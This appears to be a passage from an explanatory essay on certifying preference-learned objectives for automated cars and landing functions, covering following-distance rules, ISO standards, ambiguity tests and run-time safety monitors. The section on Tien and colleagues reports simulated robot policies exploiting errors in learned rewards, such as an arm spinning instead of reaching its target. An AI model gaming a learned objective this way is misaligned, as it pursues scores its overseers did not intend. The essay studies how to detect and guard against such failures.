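Suppose the recorded drivers typically leave a gap of 1.2 seconds in slow motorway traffic at 60 km/h. The fitted ratio $b/a$ is then 1.44, and the automated car also leaves 1.2 seconds, or 20 metres. Passengers who try gaps of 1.2 and 1.6 seconds prefer the shorter one because fewer cars cut in. The objective therefore matches both the drivers' behaviour and the passengers' preference.

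But Regulation No. 157 requires a car at that speed to leave a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. Complying would require a ratio of at least 2.56, 78 percent higher than the fitted value.

Above 60 km/h, the regulation refers to the minimum following distances of the country where the car is driving. In Austria, according to oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance*, drivers must be able to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Britain's Highway Code advises at least two seconds on fast roads in dry weather and at least twice that in the wet.

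Whether 1.2 seconds is enough to stop depends on the brakes. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticised draft EU rules for requiring "sufficient space" without defining it, and offered a formula. If both cars are travelling at speed $v$ and the rear car doesn't accelerate during its reaction time $\rho$, the minimum gap is

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2\beta_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v^2}{2\beta_{\text{front}}},$$

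where each $\beta$ is how hard that car brakes. Take a speed of 130 km/h, a reaction time of half a second, and braking of 8 m/s² in front and 6 m/s² behind. The rear car needs 45 metres, and a gap of 1.2 seconds gives it 43. If it can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 67. Someone has to choose these figures too, but a reviewer can at least test the car's brakes.

Engineers could solve the problem by fixing a minimum gap and letting the learned weight choose only among longer gaps, much as Motional did with its safety filter. But the minimum has to change when the car crosses a border. In comments on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that an audit is not enough to show that a vehicle obeys another country's traffic rules, and called for real driving tests in that country.

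### The ISO standards

Carmakers also use standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which deal with different causes of harm.

| Standard | What it adds | Example for following distance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Protection against faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software errors | A failed sensor reports 60 metres when the gap is 20 |
| ISO 21448 | Protection against hazards when nothing has broken, but the design is inadequate or people foreseeably misuse it | Low sun hides the car ahead, or the intended gap is too short |
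| ISO/PAS 8800 | Guidance on safety for AI components, including their data and the argument that they are safe enough | The training data contain hardly any wet motorways |

ISO 26262 is the road vehicle standard closest to DO-178C. It grades hazards from A to D, with D the most demanding, and requires developers to trace safety requirements into the design and software. A gap of 1.2 seconds could pass this process if the requirements specified it.

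ISO 21448 addresses the mistake more directly because it covers incomplete or wrong specifications. Engineers look for situations where the intended behaviour is itself dangerous, then change the design or restrict where it operates. For a learned objective, they would look for situations where the behaviour it ranks highest causes harm. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds questions about whether the recordings represent the roads where the car will drive. None of the three documents specifies how long the gap should be, so engineers still need the traffic rules and the careful-driver benchmark.

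### Should aviation copy this approach?

The UN regulation puts more weight than DO-178C on how a vehicle behaves in test scenarios and after release, and less on tracing each requirement into code. But aviation authorities also expect manufacturers of low-visibility automatic landing systems to simulate many landings and show that the chance of touching down more than 2,700 feet past the start of the runway is about one in a million.

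The landing function from the DO-178C example illustrates the case for going further. It floats on short wet runways although its software meets every requirement. A scenario test on such a runway would reveal the float even if the testers did not know about the weights. A safety case would also require the manufacturer to argue openly that it had struck the right balance between a soft touchdown and runway length, which DO-178C does not.

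Monitoring could help because some warning signs appear long before an accident. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested several of these signs on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a randomly chosen crash was compared with a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the distance to the car ahead ranked the crash as riskier 88.3 percent of the time. Airlines already record flight data, so they could track the runway left after each landing in the same way and notice a pattern of long floats before an aircraft overran the runway.

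Accidents are a much poorer guide to safety in aviation than on the road. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 10,000 cars each driving 3,000 hours a year at an average of 30 miles per hour would have about 11 deaths a year, so a much more dangerous system would soon be noticed. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have a hazardous failure only about once in three years at the permitted rate. Most of the evidence that an aircraft is safe therefore has to come before release.

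Mistakes are also harder to recover from in the air. An automated car in trouble can often stop in its lane, while an aircraft floating along a short runway has seconds to climb away. Scenario tests cover only situations that someone thought to include. Tracing code to requirements can expose code that no requirement calls for and no test has run, which is a good reason to add road-style evidence to DO-178C rather than replace the standard with it.

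The careful-driver benchmark would be a weaker standard for equipment failures than aviation's numerical targets, which don't depend on how often pilots make mistakes. It would be more useful for choices that have no numerical target, such as how much runway to give up for a softer touchdown. A reviewer could then ask what a careful and competent captain would do on that runway, even if most captains habitually float before touching down.

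## An evidence file for a preference-learned objective

To show that the landing function does what a careful captain would do, its manufacturer would need evidence about the pilots, the objective fitted to their choices, and the resulting landings. Existing rules and guidance call for some of this evidence. Researchers have proposed methods that could supply more, but they tested most of these methods on robots and simulated cars.

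With weights of 0.5 for smoothness, 0.2 for speed near the ground and 0.3 for acceleration, the function wrongly ranks the floated landing highest on a short wet runway. A useful evidence file would show this mistake before approval.

| Evidence | What existing rules and guidance ask for | What the manufacturer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' answers | Complete, correctly labelled and representative data (EASA's guidance) | A record of who answered, and repeated questions |
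| Accuracy | A test on independent data (EASA's guidance) | A comparison with the pilots' own consistency |
| Ambiguity | Validation of requirements in general (ARP4754B) | Landings derived from many objectives that fit the data |
| Resulting landings | Tests against the requirements (DO-178C and ARP4754B) | A fresh judgement by pilots |
| Gravest hazards | A safety assessment with probability limits (FAA rules) | Fixed limits outside the learned weights, and a separate monitor |
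| Later changes | Change control (DO-178C) | A repeat of the tests after every refit, and checks on landings in service |

### Who answered, and how consistently

The file should list each pilot's experience, employer and usual aircraft, and state whether the engineers asked for the pilot's own opinion or the airline's. To check that preferences are stable, the engineers should show each pilot some pairs twice, several days apart and in a different order.

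Suppose ten pilots compare the firm landing with the float on a short wet runway. Six choose the firm landing 99 percent of the time, and four choose the float 99 percent of the time. Together, they choose the firm landing in 59.8 percent of their answers. In a Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 1, that corresponds to a cost difference of

$$\ln\frac{0.598}{0.402} \approx 0.4.$$

The first group's answers on their own imply a difference of 4.6 in favour of the firm landing, and the second group's imply the same difference in favour of the float. The pooled weights therefore describe a pilot who hardly cares which landing the aircraft makes, which isn't true of any of the ten. If a slightly smoother approach cut the cost of the float by 0.5, the planner would switch to the float, even though a reduction that small wouldn't change any of the ten pilots' minds.

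The pilots have consistent but different preferences. When asked the same question twice, each pilot gives the same answer about 98 percent of the time, but two different pilots agree only about 47 percent of the time. If the pilots were all equally unsure, the two figures would be about the same.

Engineers should then fit separate weights for each group and ask why they differ. One group may fly an aircraft with weaker brakes, in which case the objective needs a term for braking. If the pilots simply disagree, someone has to choose between them, and the file should record who chose and why. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for learning from several imperfect sources, but they assume that the sources deviate by a limited amount from one true objective. Here there are two, so someone still has to choose.

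### Accuracy on unseen comparisons

Next, the engineers test the fitted objective on 400 comparisons that they kept out of the fitting. If it predicts 360 of them correctly, its accuracy is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of

$$0.90 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{400}} = 0.90 \pm 0.03,$$

or roughly 87 to 93 percent.

This calculation assumes 400 independent answers. If eight pilots gave 50 answers each, each pilot's answers probably resemble one another. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the 400 answers to the equivalent of 116 independent ones and widens the interval to about 84.5 to 95.5 percent. Asking more pilots would narrow the interval faster than asking the same pilots more questions.

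Whether 90 percent is good depends on how consistent the pilots are. If they repeat their answers 82 percent of the time, no objective could predict more than 90 percent of them, by the same calculation as for air traffic controllers ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$). If they do so 98 percent of the time, the limit is about 99 percent, and the objective is missing something the pilots care about. The engineers should then check whether the 40 wrong predictions share a feature, such as a crosswind.

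### Objectives that fit equally well

The float would not show up in this test if all 400 comparisons came from long dry runways, and more comparisons of the same kind may not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows exactly what each kind of data leaves undetermined. If pilots never made mistakes, their comparisons would reveal only the order of the landings. Suppose they rank a smooth landing above a firm one and a firm one above a bounce, and that in gusty wind an attempt at a smooth landing has an even chance of ending in a bounce. Scores of 10, 6 and 0 fit this ranking and make the firm landing the better choice, because 6 is more than the average of 10 and 0. Scores of 10, 4 and 0 also fit the ranking, but they favour attempting the smooth landing.

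Pilots' occasional mistakes can help, because a pilot who rarely confuses two landings presumably sees a large difference between them. This works only if the mistakes follow the formula the engineers assumed.

A change in how the aircraft responds can cause a more serious problem. The same paper proves that, for many kinds of data, the learned reward can be almost arbitrary wherever the vehicle responds differently in service than it did during learning. On a wet runway, for example, the brakes slow the aircraft less. The proof allows reward functions far more flexible than a formula with three weights. But the engineers chose that formula, so its simplicity is no evidence of what pilots want on wet runways.

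The manufacturer could test for ambiguity in four steps:

1. Find several hundred objectives that predict the pilots' choices about as well as the best one. Include some with terms that the compared landings never put to the test.
2. Work out the best policy for each objective.
3. Fly all the policies in a simulator, in every condition where the function may operate.
4. Report the worst result, and ask pilots to judge the landings on which the policies differ most.

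The first two steps approximate the set of policies that could still be the best given the data so far, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the undominated set.

For example, three objectives all fit comparisons from long dry runways. The third uses the original weights but adds a penalty of 3 for stopping with less than 1,000 feet of runway left, which never happened in those comparisons.

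| Objective | Cost of firm landing | Cost of float | Excess cost of firm landing | Excess cost of float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Original weights plus the runway penalty | 4.9 | 7.3 | 0 | 2.4 |

Regret, or excess cost, is how much worse a landing is than the best one available under the same objective. Researchers who want a policy that performs well under several plausible objectives can minimise either the worst regret or the worst absolute cost. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses regret. An objective that assigns a high cost to every landing would dominate a comparison of absolute costs, but not one of regrets.

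With only the first two objectives, the float looks safer, because its worst regret is 0.3 and the firm landing's is 0.6. Adding the third raises the float's worst regret to 2.4 and reverses the result. The test therefore works only if someone includes an objective that counts the remaining runway. Safety engineers should help choose the extra terms, since they have already listed the ways a landing can go wrong.

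Measuring how far apart the objectives are, without deriving any landings from them, is an unreliable shortcut. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a measure, but warns that the result depends on how researchers represent the reward functions. A small shift in the landing function's weights can also switch the choice of landing, while a much larger shift may leave it unchanged.

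### A driver's test for objectives

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose checking an existing objective with a short "driver's test". Each question is a pair of behaviours, and the tester already knows which is better. If the pilots agree that the firm landing is better on the short wet runway, its cost must be lower than the float's:

$$6w_s + 2w_v + 5w_a < 3w_s + 8w_v + 4w_a,$$

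which simplifies to $3w_s + w_a < 6w_v$. With the fitted weights, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 1.2, so the objective fails. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the sides are 1.5 and 1.8, and it passes.

Enough well-chosen questions can confine the weights to a region where every objective leads to the right behaviour. The test can be short because it only has to check whether the weights are in that region, without estimating them. In simulated driving with synthetic preferences, the best tests separated good objectives from bad ones with 100 percent accuracy, and one needed only six questions. In a small trial with real people's preferences, accuracy fell to 72 percent, which is far too low for approving an aircraft.

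Brown and colleagues' proofs for this kind of test assume that the tester and the machine describe behaviour with the same features, and that the machine always takes the best action under its objective. If the pilots care about remaining runway and the objective has no term for it, a pass on six questions may be weak evidence that the objective matches their preferences. The test also suits an objective installed on board better than a trained policy, because engineers can calculate which landing the objective scores higher but can only watch what the policy does. Brown and colleagues show that checking individual actions can't prove that a policy fully matches the tester's objective.

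### Landings that exploit errors in the objective

An objective can predict people's choices very well and still produce terrible behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted objectives for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each. They then trained one policy on each learned objective and another on the true objective that had generated the comparisons.

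| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned objective | Success with true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the first task, the robot arm learned to fold up and spin. Fast movement correlated slightly with success in the training data, so the learned objective rewarded it, and spinning earned far more of this reward than reaching the target. Under the learned objective, the spinning policy scored 45.0 points on average and the policy trained on the true objective scored 3.4. In the feeding task, nearly all the examples approached the patient's mouth from the front, and the learned objective rewarded moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

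These failures follow from how optimisation works. Suppose a planner chooses among 1,000 equally good landings, and the objective's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out to zero across the 1,000 landings, but the highest-scoring landing is overrated by 3.2 on average. A test on randomly chosen landings would miss this, because the planner picks the landing the objective overrates most.

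Tien and colleagues also found that when the feeding objective had no information about whether food stayed on the spoon, success fell from 97 to 4 percent. A landing function without information about the runway surface could go wrong in a similar way. Errors in the answers also did more harm than in the experiments with jets and air taxis. With some kinds of simulated human error, the objective was as accurate on unseen comparisons as before, but the robot's performance collapsed. When the team penalised policies for straying from the training data, the results got worse.

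The manufacturer therefore has to run a new evaluation of the finished policy. Pilots should see its landings mixed with those of a conventional controller and of other pilots, without knowing which is which. The sample should include the landings that the objective scores highest and those least like any in the original comparisons. Comparisons don't show whether a landing is good enough, so the pilots should also say whether each one is acceptable. If they reject some and the engineers refit the objective, the next round needs new landings, because the old ones are now part of the training data.

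An easier check is whether the objective ranks clearly bad behaviour above clearly good behaviour. According to the thesis *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), researchers have proposed eight sanity checks for hand-written driving objectives. For landing, engineers could check whether the objective ever ranks running off the end of the runway above climbing away for another attempt. The thesis evaluates its own learned policy by measuring how closely a robot's path follows a person's demonstration. This measure is harder to apply to landings, because pilots may accept many different landings.

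The number of landings matters too. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) point out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 both give a success rate of 100 percent. If every true success rate is equally likely before testing, ten successes give a 43 percent probability that the true rate is above 95 percent. After 200 successes, that probability is over 99.99 percent. They use such probabilities to decide whether to approve a controller, reject it or keep testing.

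### Rare events

No practical number of comparisons or test landings can show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. If each landing fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent landings without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This drops to 5 percent when $np$ is about 3. After $n$ landings without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that

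$$p < \frac{3}{n}.$$

If pilots see 400 of the function's landings and none is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous landings could still be as high as 0.75 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion landings. At 40 seconds per comparison, a pilot working without a break would need about 3,800 years to make three billion comparisons. Simulators are much faster, but three billion simulated landings would not test the function on a kind of standing water or sensor fault that the simulator leaves out.

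Designers shouldn't rely on the learned weights to prevent the most serious hazards, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in smoothness can outweigh any penalty for using up the runway. In the Chase task, even a large penalty didn't always keep the fast jet above its minimum altitude.

Other fields separate targets from limits. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of radiotherapy for cervical cancer as its main example. A doctor might aim to keep the dose to the bladder below 513 centigrays (a soft bound) and insist that it stay below 601 (a hard bound). The method learns how the doctor trades one aim against another between those bounds. It also lets the doctor move both kinds of bound after seeing which plans are possible. A landing function shouldn't allow that, because a pilot's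 preference for soft touchdowns doesn't justify a greater risk of overrunning the runway.

Their method also searches just outside the bounds for better options that the doctor may have overlooked. Engineers could use a similar search to find out how much a limit worsens performance. If moving the latest permitted touchdown point by 50 feet made landings much softer, the safety engineers could consider whether the limit was too strict and record their decision.

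### Run-time assurance

Suppose the aircraft needs 4,000 feet to stop on a wet 6,000-foot runway and must have 1,000 feet to spare, so it has to touch down in the first 1,000 feet. The firm landing touches down at 900 feet and leaves 1,100 feet to spare, while the float touches down at 1,450 feet and leaves only 550. A fixed limit would remove the float before the planner compared any costs, much as Motional's filter removes unsafe trajectories before its network scores the rest.

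A limit inside the planner doesn't help if the planner fails or the aircraft doesn't follow the plan. For these cases, engineers use run-time assurance, in which a simpler monitor checks the complex controller and takes over when the aircraft nears a safety limit. During the flare, the monitor would keep predicting the touchdown point. If that point moved beyond 1,000 feet, the monitor would disconnect the learned function, and a conventional controller would climb away. At 130 knots the aircraft covers about 220 feet a second, so a two-second delay would use up 440 feet.

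This kind of monitor needs only a few inputs, such as height, speed, position and runway condition, so engineers can write its requirements in words and trace them to code in the usual way.

The monitor also makes the required testing feasible. Suppose the learned function would cause a dangerous landing once in 10,000 flights, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those cases. If the two fail independently, a dangerous landing happens once in 100 million flights. Testers could support each figure with about 30,000 failure-free trials, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take about 300 million. But if both systems rely on the same report that a wet runway is dry, they will fail together, and multiplying the two probabilities understates the risk. The monitor should therefore have its own source of data, or assume the runway is wet unless it has good evidence that the surface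 is dry.

Monitors also have drawbacks. A cautious one would trigger many unnecessary climbs, which use fuel, disrupt other traffic and carry some risk. A monitor also can't correct a poor balance between smoothness and runway length if every landing stays within the limits.

### Changes and monitoring in service

After approval, the manufacturer may want to refit the weights with answers from more pilots. DO-178C already requires control over changes to the software and its parameter files. For a learned objective, the controlled record should also include the comparisons, the instructions given to the pilots, the features and the fitting program, so that another team could reproduce the weights. After even a small change in the weights, the manufacturer should repeat the ambiguity test and review the landings again.

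The manufacturer also has to check whether the conditions it tested still apply. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a South African study based on published work and interviews with experts, recommends monitoring a system's inputs and outputs for drift from what developers saw during training. The landing function's inputs would drift if an airline began flying to shorter runways, and its outputs would drift if touchdowns gradually moved further along the runway. The study also finds that practical guidance on assurance during operation is still vague.

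Takeovers by the monitor could provide an early warning. If testing predicted one takeover per 1,000 landings, the first 5,000 landings should produce about five. Fifteen or more would occur by chance only about once in 4,400 such periods, so the manufacturer should investigate a count that high. It should also record takeovers by pilots, because pilots may dislike landings that are within every limit.

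### Approving the behaviour or the objective

Regulators could reasonably disagree about how much of this file they need. Some would approve the behaviour and ignore the objective, because passengers experience only the landing and many different weights can produce the same one. Jiang and Yang designed their method on this principle. It checks whether landings meet limits on position, speed and pitch, and works the same way for learned and conventional controllers. Reviewers of ACAS X also judged its behaviour in simulation and didn't have to prove that each penalty was correct.

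The other side would treat the objective as a requirement and validate it, because an on-board planner will encounter combinations of wind, weight and runway that nobody tested, and the objective determines what the aircraft does in those cases. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that their probabilities hold only for the conditions assumed in testing. A regulator who has examined the objective has at least some basis for predicting how the aircraft will behave in other conditions.

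The Overarching Properties, which grew out of an FAA workshop in 2015, provide a way to test both positions. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them as three properties that should together justify approving a product:

- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is a correct and complete account of what the stakeholders want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the record says, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
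- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The properties are not official guidance, and Holloway says that nobody has yet conclusively shown that they are sufficient.

Suppose the regulator ignores the objective, and the record contains only the limits of 180 feet per minute and 1,500 feet. The float meets both, so the function has Correctness. It lacks Intent, because the record leaves out the pilots' wish for a firm landing on a short wet runway. Innocuity also makes the objective hard to ignore, because the record doesn't call for a smoothness weight of 0.5 and the manufacturer would have to show that this weight does no harm. Adding a requirement for 1,000 feet to spare would fix the safety problem. But no one would have checked how the function balances softness against runway length inside that limit, and that balance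 is the reason for asking pilots.

If the regulator accepts the cost formula as the record, the float is what the record calls for, because it has the lowest cost. The function again has Correctness, and Innocuity no longer helps, because it covers only parts that the record doesn't call for. The assessment then depends on Intent, which is whether the formula captures what the stakeholders want, including regulators and safety engineers as well as the test pilots who made the comparisons. Tien's results show that accurate predictions can't settle this, so even a regulator who starts from the objective has to look at the landings it produces.

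The framework also assumes, without requiring proof, that stakeholders know enough to express what they want. Pilots' comparisons may count as expressing it, but only for landings like those they saw.

Experience with simpler functions suggests that Intent will be the hardest property to show. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway) describes a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. Its developers could show Innocuity, but could not fully show Intent or Correctness because they couldn't establish that their data were representative. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied both EASA's guidance and the Overarching Properties to a network that identifies cabin lights from their electrical behaviour, and listed the validation of intent among the open research questions. Intent will probably be harder to show for a preference-learned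 landing objective, because the right balance between softness and runway length is a matter of judgement, whereas a light's type is known and a battery's condition can be measured.

Holloway imagines an infallible oracle who can say whether a product has all three properties. A regulator with this oracle could approve a landing system without knowing how it was built. Test landings approximate the oracle only for the conditions they cover. The case for judging behaviour alone is therefore strongest when tests can cover nearly everything the system will do and the result is easy to measure, as with near-collisions in ACAS X. It is weaker for an on-board planner that will use the same weights on thousands of runways.

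A regulator should base approval of the landing function on the landings and use the objective to decide which landings to examine. The ambiguity test would point to short wet runways, where the pilots would reject the float. If the manufacturer couldn't correct the weights, the regulator could still consider approving the function for long dry runways only.
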